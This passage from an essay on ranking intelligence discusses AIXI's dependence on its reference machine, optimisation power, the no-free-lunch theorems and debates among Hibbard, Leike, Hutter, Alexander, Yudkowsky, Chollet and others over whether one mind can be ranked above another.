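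AIXI can also lose its top rank when the reference machine changes. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible moves over the first n steps and gives no reward for any of them, while another agent receives the maximum reward at every step. If early rewards carry most of the weight and the new reference machine favours this environment, the other agent can score higher than the AIXI defined with the original machine.

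Legg and Hutter had replied to the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing out that Υ doesn't weight environments equally. Hibbard examined equal weighting. He modeled environments as finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and required that no machine return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent has the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

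For any state and action, the proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward they give for that action in that state. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, which it can reach only once. Every possible reward is therefore equally common at each step, whatever the agent has learned so far.

A two-round game with two buttons, each paying 0 or 1, shows why the ban on repeated states matters. If each button pays the same in both rounds, there are four possible environments. One agent presses left first, then presses the same button again if it paid and switches if it didn't. It earns 2, 2, 1 and 0 in the four environments, an average of 1.25. Another agent also presses left first but then does the opposite, and it averages 0.75. Now suppose the second round's payments are unrelated to the first's. There are then sixteen equally weighted environments, and both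 agents average 1.

Hibbard argued that the ban on repeated states fits the physical universe because of the second law of thermodynamics. If a measure weighted all machines that never repeat a state equally, no mind would count as more intelligent than another. People still learn from experience, because new situations resemble old ones without repeating them exactly. He concluded that a useful measure needs weights that let an agent predict the future from the past.

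### How badly AIXI can do

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad reference machine can affect AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Their analysis discounts later rewards instead of capping the total, and it covers a slightly larger class of environments. Given any computable agent, such as one that does nothing, they construct starting weights that make AIXI imitate it:

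1. They take an ordinary universal weighting, whose average over environments behaves like a single environment.
2. They add a "dogmatic" environment that behaves identically for as long as AIXI acts like the chosen agent. After any other action, it pays 0 forever.
3. They give the dogmatic environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns the dogmatic environment 100 times the probability of the ordinary mixture. Any departure from the chosen agent's behaviour then has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from continuing, it never departs. It also never discovers its mistake, because the dogmatic environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations and rewards until it departs.

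This resemblance is essential. Armstrong's forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* includes a simpler example, in which a "Hell" environment gives a small reward for the output "0". A commenter objected that AIXI would quickly learn it wasn't in Hell, because the reward wouldn't arrive. The commenter suggested a Hell that returned the same rewards and inputs as the standard mixture, so that an agent could qualify as an AIXI and still output "I am stupid" for a very long time.

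Leike and Hutter concluded that an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, Υ. An unchanged AIXI can also score near the minimum if the measure gives enough weight to a single environment, one that gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. With a suitable weighting, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective".

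AIXI can also fail at elementary tasks. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the imitated agent gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third right, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses among slot machines with unknown average payments, AIXI can stay forever at any machine that pays something on average. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had cited proofs that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in several kinds of problem, including bandit and prediction problems. Leike and Hutter found that this cannot be guaranteed in general without further assumptions about the reference machine.

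Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine on which all agents tie. There are two actions, and only the first m steps count. Every program on this machine begins with m bits. If the kth bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's kth action for the other one before passing it to the environment. With m = 3 there are eight possible beginnings, all of the same length and so of equal weight. Across these eight, any sequence of three actions, such as left-left-left, turns into each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Every computable environment still has some weight on this machine. The result fails if more than m steps count on the same machine, and Leike and Hutter regard the construction as unnatural.

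### Proposed repairs

An obvious response is to admit only natural reference machines, which requires a satisfactory definition of "natural" that nobody has found. Leike and Hutter describe how Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines, using the probability that one machine simulates another, based on the length of the translation program. No such distribution exists. Another proposal is to require short translations to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the problem to the choice of that machine.

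Their own figures suggest that the limit on translations would also have to be very tight. On the machine with the dogmatic environment, ordinary programs need only about −log₂ ε extra bits, or ten bits when ε is a thousandth. The translation in the other direction must describe the imitated agent, which takes few bits if the agent does nothing.

Others have changed the agent instead. AIXI goes wrong because it starts collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its initial weights. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent by Lattimore that explores more. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best performance still achievable shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. Even an agent that walks into an inescapable trap soon meets this standard, since no agent could do well there. BayesExp also has to explore by taking actions that it has calculated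 are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

Hibbard proposed more realistic test environments, written in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length and with observations and actions expressed as numbers. Short programs with arithmetic operations tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so an agent can apply what it learned in one situation to others like it. The lower limit prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. This test would rank agents over environments that someone has chosen for their resemblance to the physical world. Hibbard acknowledged this, writing that a useful measure depends on how the weights it gives environments abstract from our world.

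Hibbard later replaced the weighted sum altogether in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. He objected that Υ gives little credit for difficult environments and no time to learn before rewards count. He proposed a prediction game instead. In each round, the agent guesses the next bit and an environment called an evader produces it. The agent passes if it makes no wrong guesses after some round. Its intelligence is the highest number m such that it passes against every evader with at most m internal states. The number of rounds it needs serves as a finer measure.

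An evader with a single state must always produce 0, always produce 1, copy the agent's previous guess, or produce the opposite of that guess. An agent that always predicts the bit it has just seen passes against the first three. Against the fourth, it is wrong in every second round forever, so its intelligence is 0.

A better agent lists all evaders with up to m states, simulates each one, crosses out any that gives a wrong bit, and predicts with the first one left. It eventually predicts any evader on the list correctly, so for every level there is a finite-state agent that passes it. But an evader with more states can simulate all agents up to a given size in the same way and output the opposite of their predictions, so no finite-state agent passes every level.

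The finite-state version of the hierarchy doesn't depend on a reference machine, but it does depend on the choice of task. An agent must also succeed against every evader at a level to pass it, so an agent that fails against one single-state evader scores 0, even if it can predict every other evader with up to a hundred states. A higher-level agent can also do worse than a lower-level one against evaders outside the levels the higher-level agent has passed.

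### No agent dominates another

If the weights are the problem, the strictest solution is to drop them and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it dominates the other. Over all computable environments, this ranks no two agents that perform differently. For deterministic agents, the pair of environments described earlier proves this. Both environments lead the agents to the point where they first act differently, then one rewards only the first agent's action and the other rewards only the second's. Because total reward is capped at 1, the size of that reward depends on what the agents have already received. If each has received a total of S by that point, and S is less than 1, each environment gives 1 − S for its favoured action and nothing afterwards. The favoured agent finishes with 1 and the other with S, so each agent does better in one of the two environments and neither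 dominates.

Each agent earns more than the other in at least one environment, so neither dominates. These two environments are computable even if the agents aren't, because each program needs to contain only a finite history and one action. If the rewards in that history already total 1, there is no reward left to distribute, so agents that differ only after such histories earn the same in every environment.

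The argument also works for agents that act partly at random. Suppose that, where their behaviour first differs, the first agent is more likely than the second to press left. Since each agent's probabilities add up to 1, the first must be less likely than the second to take some other action. The first agent then does better on average in an environment that rewards pressing left, and the second does better in one that rewards the other action.

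Legg and Hutter's random agent and one-step agent show how large the reversal can be. Suppose an environment with two actions gives a reward of 1/4 for the agent's first action, whichever it is, and then 3/4 for repeating it. If the one-step agent values an untried action at zero, it has a 95% chance of repeating its first action. Its expected total reward is 0.96, against 0.63 for the random agent. If the environment instead gives the 3/4 for switching actions, the one-step agent's expected total is only 0.29, while the random agent's is still 0.63. Each agent averages 0.625 over the two environments.

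Leike and Hutter published a version of this proof as a theorem about Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal over a class of environments if no other agent dominates it there. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains a similar result for prediction. Leike and Hutter showed that this property, which had seemed to set AIXI apart, belongs to every agent when the class includes all computable environments. For any agent and rival, they construct a "buddy environment" that leads to the point where the two act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the agent's action and 0 forever for any other. This works even for an agent that does nothing. The construction needs only finite-state environments, so the theorem also holds for any smaller class that contains all of these.

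Even before this theorem, Pareto optimality was little help in predicting which agent would do better in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving system. It starts out with a great deal of knowledge about Earth, so it would drive much more safely than AIXI, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Dominance becomes possible when the environments that reverse the ranking are excluded. Alexander considers environments that never give negative rewards and always give 0 for the action "skip". Suppose one agent keeps playing, while a copy of it skips forever once its total reward reaches 1. The first agent never gets less than the copy in these environments, and it gets more in any where it receives further reward after reaching 1. If rewards can be negative, the copy may do better by stopping before it loses reward.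 Alexander infers that the agents' ranking should then depend on how much risk one is willing to accept.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander's main proposal lies between dominance and a weighted average. It counts which agent does better in each environment but ignores by how much, so a lead of 10,000 points counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. He defends this by noting that anyone can multiply all the rewards in an environment by a constant without changing anything else.

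A simple majority of environments won't do, because of the circle described earlier. Suppose three agents each press one button forever: A presses red, B green and C blue. Three environments pay as follows:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (red) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (green) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C (blue) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. Ranking the agents by a weighted average of their scores avoids this circle, but the order then depends on the weights. With equal weights, all three agents average 0.5. If environment 1 counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, A scores 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.45. Moving the extra weight to environment 2 would put B first.

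Alexander replaces "most environments" with a list of winning sets. If the environments in which A beats B form a winning set, A ranks above B. The list has to follow four rules:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- For every set, either it or the set of all remaining environments wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets also wins.

Mathematicians call such a list an ultrafilter. The rule about overlaps makes the ranking transitive. If A beats B throughout one winning set and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both sets. That overlap is also a winning set, so A ranks above C.

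The same rule explains why the method fails with only three environments. If the sets {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} in the table all won, the empty set would have to win too, because the overlap of {1, 3} and {1, 2} is {1}, which has nothing in common with {2, 3}. So at least one of the three sets must lose. If {2, 3} loses, then {1} wins, and environment 1 alone determines every comparison.

The same result holds for any finite number of environments. There are only finitely many winning sets, so the set of environments they all share also wins. This shared set contains a single environment, which is the dictator in Arrow's theorem. If it contained more, one could split it into two parts. Either the first part wins, or everything outside it wins. In the second case, the second part also wins, because it is the overlap between two winning sets, the shared set and everything outside the first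 part. Either way, a set smaller than the shared set would win, which is impossible because every winning set contains the shared set.

This argument fails when there are infinitely many environments. We can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let every set of the form "all environments from number n onwards" win. Any finite number of these sets share an environment, but no environment belongs to all of them. The overlap rule covers only finitely many sets at a time, so it never forces the empty set to win. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that the voting methods that meet Arrow's other two conditions correspond exactly to ultrafilters. Those without a dictator correspond to the free ultrafilters, which contain no single-environment set.

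The drawback of a free ultrafilter is that no finite set of environments affects the ranking. If A beats B in the first trillion environments and B beats A in all the rest, B ranks higher. Under Υ, however, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Anyone comparing two real minds observes them in only finitely many environments, so under a free ultrafilter those observations alone could never determine which ranks higher.

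The ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter, as it did before on the choice of weights. Suppose there are infinitely many irrelevant variations of each of the three environments in the table. Every free ultrafilter makes exactly one of the three kinds a winning set, and the other two kinds then have no effect. The order is A, B, C under one choice, B, C, A under another, and C, A, B under a third, and the environments give no reason to prefer any of these choices. Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a "catch-all parameter" that might account for complications such as attitudes to risk.

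In return, the method yields theorems about how agents compare. For example, Alexander forms a team from agents A and B that acts as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B above B′, their team ranks above the team of A′ and B′. This can fail under a weighted average. A might do slightly worse than A′ in even environments and far better in odd ones, while B does slightly worse than B′ in odd environments and far better in even ones. A and B would each have the higher average, but their team would do worse than the other team in every environment. Under an ultrafilter, either the even or the odd environments form a winning set, so the teams' ranking depends only on how A compares with A′ or only on how B compares with B′.

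In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alexander and Pedersen examined whether the ranking also depends on how the mathematical model represents agents and environments. Researchers use several versions of the model and usually treat the differences as unimportant. Some differences are harmless. If one version allows any whole number as a reward and another only even numbers, a simple wrapper can double or halve the rewards. Alexander and Pedersen define a faithful conversion as one that turns each agent of the first version into an agent of the second, and each environment of the second into an environment of the first, without changing which of two agents does better. They prove that such a conversion preserves the result of the vote, provided one converts the ultrafilter in the corresponding way.

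Alexander and Pedersen then compare versions in which agents or environments are deterministic with versions that allow chance, and prove that no faithful conversion exists between some of them. Some of their proofs require whole-number rewards, and they don't know whether the results hold for fractional rewards. A faithful conversion guarantees that the ranking is preserved, but the ranking might be preserved without one, so the lack of a conversion doesn't prove that any two agents change places in the ranking.

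## 2008 to 2026: the argument that real environments are alike

Every ranking over all computable environments depends on a choice that mathematics alone doesn't settle, such as which reference machine or ultrafilter to use. Defenders of a default ranking try to avoid this problem by excluding nearly all of those environments, because they care about the real world. They argue that real environments are similar enough for one agent's lead over another to carry over between them. They measure that lead by optimisation power, which Yudkowsky defined in 2008.

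### Optimisation power in bits

Calculating an agent's optimisation power requires two things: the agent's order of preference among the possible outcomes, and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. In simple cases, counting is enough:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the score for a one-in-a-million outcome as 19.9 bits.

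In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising such a good outcome would be to someone who believed that no agent was at work. An observer usually also has to infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour, and Yudkowsky requires that assuming a mind with those preferences improve the observer's predictions by more than it complicates them. For example, if a coin always lands heads, an observer can predict this without assuming that the coin "wants" to. He didn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

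Yudkowsky also defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the raw score in a single domain. This again raises the question of which domains to include.

Unlike Legg and Hutter's model, this measure uses the agent's own goal, which can give odd results when goals differ. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Someone who most wants to watch television at home would score extremely high every evening. A fair comparison of two minds has to give them the same goal.

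If two agents have the same goal and nothing depends on chance, the one with more bits has achieved the better outcome. When chance is involved, ranking agents by average bits can reverse their ranking by average reward, even within one environment. Suppose one agent always gets the second-best of eight outcomes, while another gets the best half the time and the worst half the time. The first averages 2 bits and the second 1.5. But if the best outcome is worth 10 points, the second-best 3 and the worst 0, the first averages 3 points and the second 5.

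### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who had developed universal intelligence with Hutter, objected to the measure in an online exchange with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that a tiny target in a vast space can be trivial to hit if the space has a structure that leads towards it, such as a smooth slope, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit without such a structure.

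Two guessing games show the difference. In one, a player has to find a number between 1 and 2¹⁰⁰ and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The player can find it in about 100 guesses by halving the range each time, and success scores 100 bits. In the other, a player has to open a safe with 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible combinations, and each wrong attempt rules out only that combination. Success scores only 30 bits but takes more than 500 million attempts on average.

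A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same objection with two mathematical tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to x to get z, which is subtraction. The other is to find true-or-false values for the variables in a long logical formula that give it a chosen result, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing this. If the tasks are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both, an ordinary calculator program has as much optimisation power as a machine that could solve any such formula.

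In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky had accepted that bits don't measure difficulty and said the measure wasn't meant to describe effort. A problem that is easy for one mind may defeat another, he wrote, and chess might look pointless to a far more capable mind. He thought a measure of how impressive a solution is would need further parts, including an account of how humans search.

Others argued that the measure already accounts for limited resources. For example, an AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if its exhaustive search takes longer than that. But the score then describes a program running on particular hardware with a particular deadline. One defender accepted this and agreed that the definition fails for an algorithm considered on its own.

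Legg's objection matters less when two agents attempt the same problem under the same conditions, because the bits still show which of them did better. It matters much more when someone combines results from different problems. For example, a player who finds the number but fails to open the safe gets 100 bits, while one who opens the safe but makes no progress with the number gets about 30. The first player scores far higher overall, mainly because there are more possible numbers than combinations.

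### Attempts to repair the measure

Later proposals tried to account for circumstances. One replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. A score of 2 bits means the default probability of doing at least this well was 1/4. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution can represent this difference, but someone first has to work out how likely a taco is in each place, which the commenter considered essentially the whole problem.

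Another weakness is that the original measure does not account for how much better one outcome is than another. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach that level, and a further 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

The obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome. Like temperature scales, utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, so the measure shouldn't change when someone adds a constant to all of them or multiplies them all by a positive constant. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a measure that meets this requirement. It sets the worst outcome's utility to zero, then calculates what share of the expected utility under the default distribution comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one.

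If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the best one provides three quarters of the total, so achieving it scores 0.42 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening almost quadruples that score, to 1.58 bits, because utilities are measured from the minimum and the best outcome now provides only 1,003 units out of 3,004. An alternative based on work by John Wentworth avoids this problem, but doubling all the utilities there also doubles the score.

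A more modest proposal, in *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, is to measure how much better or worse agents do than a reference agent in the same environment. The reference agent could be one that does nothing. This gives the scores a common starting point, but comparing the differences across environments still requires a common unit. The argument for a default ranking doesn't need a perfect measure, only some reasonable way to tell which agent did better in each environment.

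### The argument from an orderly universe

*No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, argues that the theorems often don't matter in practice because the real universe is a special case, far more ordered than a random arrangement of atoms. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, likewise argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, only has to do well in one universe.

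Arbital adds that an argument from these theorems against machine intelligence fails because the same reasoning would rule out human brains. But it warns that some theorems of this kind do apply to the real world. For example, the second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines.

These points show that an agent can perform well in the real world without performing well in every possible world. The default ranking also requires the same agent to be ahead in most real environments. Yudkowsky came closest to defending this claim in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, had written an essay citing the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist.

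Yudkowsky's main example is about predicting coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. The rule starts out favouring neither side, and its estimate then changes to reflect how the coin behaves.

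Yudkowsky compares it with a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 73%, a predictor that always says 50%, and a human who can recognise patterns such as HTTHTT. To put numbers on the comparison, let an idealised pattern finder stand in for the human. It divides its initial confidence equally between Laplace's rule and a list of repeating patterns. Each predictor's penalty for a flip is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. The long-run average penalties, in bits per flip, are:

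| Source of the flips | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule | Pattern finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 73% heads | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Coin with 7% heads | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HTTHTTHTT… | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

In the long run, the pattern finder does at least as well as every other predictor on all four sources, and Laplace's rule does at least as well as either of the fixed forecasts. This ranking can still reverse early on. Over the first 200 flips, the specialist beats Laplace's rule by about 3 bits in total on average on the coin with 73% heads, but loses to it by about 280 bits on the coin with 7% heads. The pattern finder never falls more than one bit behind Laplace's rule in total, because it gives that rule half of its initial weight.

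From this Yudkowsky concludes that "for large enough milestones we can see an informal ordering" from less general methods to more general ones. More general methods succeed in a broader range of the environments that the real world tends to produce. The claim covers only large differences, and only this world. It is easier to establish for predictors, which don't affect the coin and usually have time to learn, than for agents that have to act before they know much.

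### How often similar environments reverse a ranking

Suppose that the score gap between agents A and B varies from one environment to the next, with A ahead by d on average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s, then B comes out ahead in a share of environments equal to

Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The spread s describes how much the environments differ in the features that decide who wins, so homogeneous environments have a small s.

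| Average gap ÷ spread (d/s) | Share of environments where B beats A |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Similar environments therefore tend to preserve the ranking of two agents when the gap between them is large, but do little to preserve it when the gap is small. If two agents' average scores differ by half the spread, the agent with the lower average will score higher in 31% of environments, however small the spread is. The claim that real environments seldom reverse a ranking is incomplete without the size of the gap between the agents.

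In the model, how often B beats A also depends on whether the two agents find the same environments difficult. Suppose each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 across environments and A's average lead is 5. If the two agents' scores are unrelated, B wins in 36% of environments. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, B wins in 13%. With a correlation of 0.99, B wins in about one environment in 5,000. The environments vary just as much in difficulty in all three cases. We can't tell whether both agents will find the same environments difficult just from the fact that those environments obey the same laws of physics.

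Human test scores give a rough idea of how often rankings reverse between tasks. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. If the scores are jointly normal, then in 24% of randomly chosen pairs of students, the student with the higher maths score has the lower verbal score. The figure is 36% for students whose maths scores are half a standard deviation apart, and 7% for students two standard deviations apart. These are two written tests taken by members of one species, so reversals could be much more common between more varied tasks and more varied minds.

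The post reaches the same conclusion without the mathematics. It says that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler because he would do better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and almost any similar task. It doesn't rank Einstein against Beethoven, because Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at music. It treats intelligence, like strength, as a convenient name for a group of correlated abilities. In an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly called the idea of intelligence as a single quantity "a good first approximation".

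The bell curve is itself an assumption, and it can make the formula underestimate how often reversals occur. Suppose A leads by 50 points in 80% of environments, while B leads by 5 points in the rest. The average gap is 39 points and the standard deviation is 22, so the formula predicts reversals in about 4% of environments. The true figure is 20%. Increasing A's lead in the first group would lower the prediction without changing the true figure. If some common type of environment consistently favours the weaker agent, the average gap is a poor guide to how often that agent wins.

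A simpler way to estimate the chance of a reversal is to count past wins. If A has beaten B in all ten environments where people have compared them, Laplace's rule puts the chance that B wins the next one at 1/12, or about 8%. After 100 straight wins, it is about 1%. This works only if the next environment comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, and if those differed substantially from each other, since a hundred slightly altered copies of one test provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated tests.

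*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) warns that it is easy, and common, to choose test tasks that favour particular AI agents. It also criticises Elo ratings, which give each player a number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each plays the others equally often, their ratings are equal. Elo then predicts 50% for each match, although every result is certain. Adding more copies of the scissors player raises the rock player's rating even though its play hasn't changed, so the ranking depends on which other agents are in the environment.

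### Stable in this world only

Even a ranking that held in every real environment wouldn't be strictly independent of environment. The order in the coin example reverses against an evader like Hibbard's, which always produces the side to which the pattern finder gives the lower probability. The pattern finder loses more than 1 bit on every flip where its forecast isn't exactly 50%, while the predictor that always forecasts 50% loses exactly 1. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit, writing that humans would stop functioning in a universe where the next measured charge of an electron was unrelated to earlier measurements. He also says he knows of no major technical writer in the field, himself included, who claims that problem-solving can work independently of its environment.

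He replies that such universes have no practical importance. People can walk on the Moon, which natural selection never prepared them for, because experience still helps them predict what will happen there. But the Moon is only a little outside the everyday world, and the argument leaves unclear how different an environment can be and still count as relevant.

*The Subtle Structure of the Everyday Physical World* (2008), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, argues that a definition of intelligence should take into account the special structure of the real world. In the part of the world that humans can directly perceive, for example, it helps to look for hierarchies and symmetries. Goertzel suspects that a huge number of such assumptions are useful, and that an effective mind needs them built in because discovering them all from data might take an impossible amount of computing power. He therefore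 proposes to define intelligence relative to a class C of goals and environments, weighting each environment by both its simplicity and how fully it belongs to C.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of everyday environments, as Goertzel admits, so this doesn't yet produce a usable score. Goertzel also raises the possibility that mind A has the right assumptions for the everyday world and mind B has the right ones for the world of quantum particles. A may then beat B in almost all the environments where people live, but lose to B in almost all environments at the scale of atoms. In that case, the argument from an orderly universe supports a stable ranking within each class of environments, but not a general one. The same laws of physics apply in both classes, so "our universe" is too broad a description of the class in which A leads.

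In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the human part of the universe is small, and that almost every human plan would fail in interstellar space, the deep sea or the centre of a star. This is a problem for anyone who treats success in offices and laboratories as evidence about the universe as a whole, though not a serious one for someone who wants to predict which agent will do better in an office.

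### Chollet's objection that intelligence is situational

In his 2017 essay, Chollet appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, but he also argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He doubted that a newly created human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would survive more than a few days. If he is right, an octopus's brain is better than a human's in that environment, which reverses the usual ranking.

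Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's response that the outcome is an empirical question. The part of the human brain that controls movement may be like the rule that always predicts 73% heads, or like a version of Laplace's rule that begins as if it had seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This version also starts at 73%, but it can learn. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's forecast falls to about 13% after 1,000 flips and below 8% after 10,000.

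He also questioned why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body. The delay may well be unimportant for the future of AI, but whether it matters for a ranking depends on the environment. An animal that has to escape a predator in its first hour can't benefit from what it would have learned by the third day.

Human intelligence may also depend on culture. Chollet claimed that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and that a smart human raised in the jungle is merely "a hairless ape". Yudkowsky answered that children nearly always grew up around other people, so there was no selection pressure to prepare them for life without others. His answer explains why human intelligence would depend on society, but doesn't show that it develops without one. If Chollet is right about these children, the human lead over other apes is large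 in a society and much smaller outside one.

Yudkowsky's most general reply is that the same reasoning would apply to chimpanzees and mice, which also depend on bodies and environments, yet humans are still much smarter than both. Humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whether or not anyone says that humans are smarter. This is a good answer to the claim that minds can't differ greatly in what they can achieve, but it concerns a very large gap, so it doesn't support ranking two minds that are close together.

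A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* disagreed with Chollet's conclusion but tried to strengthen Chollet's case by claiming that no algorithm beats random search on most problems. The no free lunch theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns average scores rather than how often one algorithm beats another. Even if the claim were true of all possible problems, we could not infer from it the share of real problems on which one mind beats another.

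### Whether ability carries over between domains

Armstrong expressed a different doubt in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. It might be very hard to build anything that performs well across many domains, so that generalists do much worse than specialists. He illustrated this with a model in which a mind has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three, so a serious weakness in one area reduces the value of the others. Suppose that the following minds take equal effort to build:

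| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised mind is the most powerful, although the all-rounder scores higher in two of the three abilities. Combining specialists might not help. If merging a 100, 5, 5 mind with a 5, 100, 5 mind produced only 21, 21, 5, its power would be 2,205, less than that of either original. Armstrong presented these numbers as a possibility, without measurements to support them.

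Wei Dai replied that if specialised minds were usually a better use of resources than general ones, evolution should already have produced specialists for the jobs that humans can do. Instead, humans have learned thousands of specialities that no animal evolved for, such as chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is highly specialised, and that humans are poor at many abstract tasks, such as predicting what a randomly chosen computer program will do. The other side responded that nothing with limited computing power could predict that.

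Armstrong also thought the correlation between human abilities might come from specialised parts of the brain that happen to vary together, and that AI systems need not show the same pattern. In the reversal-rate model, this would mean a larger spread and more reversals.

His other evidence was that decades of AI research had produced programs that excelled at chess or a quiz show but could do little else. That has since changed. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* notes that GPT-4 beats GPT-3 and GPT-2 on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, and attributes such broad gains to larger networks and more training data. But these models belong to a single family and learned in similar ways, so their abilities could be expected to rise together. A language model and a person, or two models with very different designs, may have much less in common.

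### Realists and pluralists

Some critics reject ranking minds altogether. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two positions that researchers often hold without stating them. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that scientists can discover and use to compare very different systems. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent in a particular kind of environment, and that there is no common standard for ranking them.

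Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert, but an animal in a forest does better with landmarks. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds, remembers thousands of locations, while other birds navigate in different ways. Realists reply that all these animals solve the same abstract problem, finding a good route with limited information, and differ only in how they do it. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing the animals.

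The ant is a real case of reversal, because its method does better than the alternatives in the desert and worse in the forest. A realist can still accept this. Oldenburg and colleagues stress that believing in one best form of intelligence doesn't imply that all systems can be ranked in a single order, because different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory.

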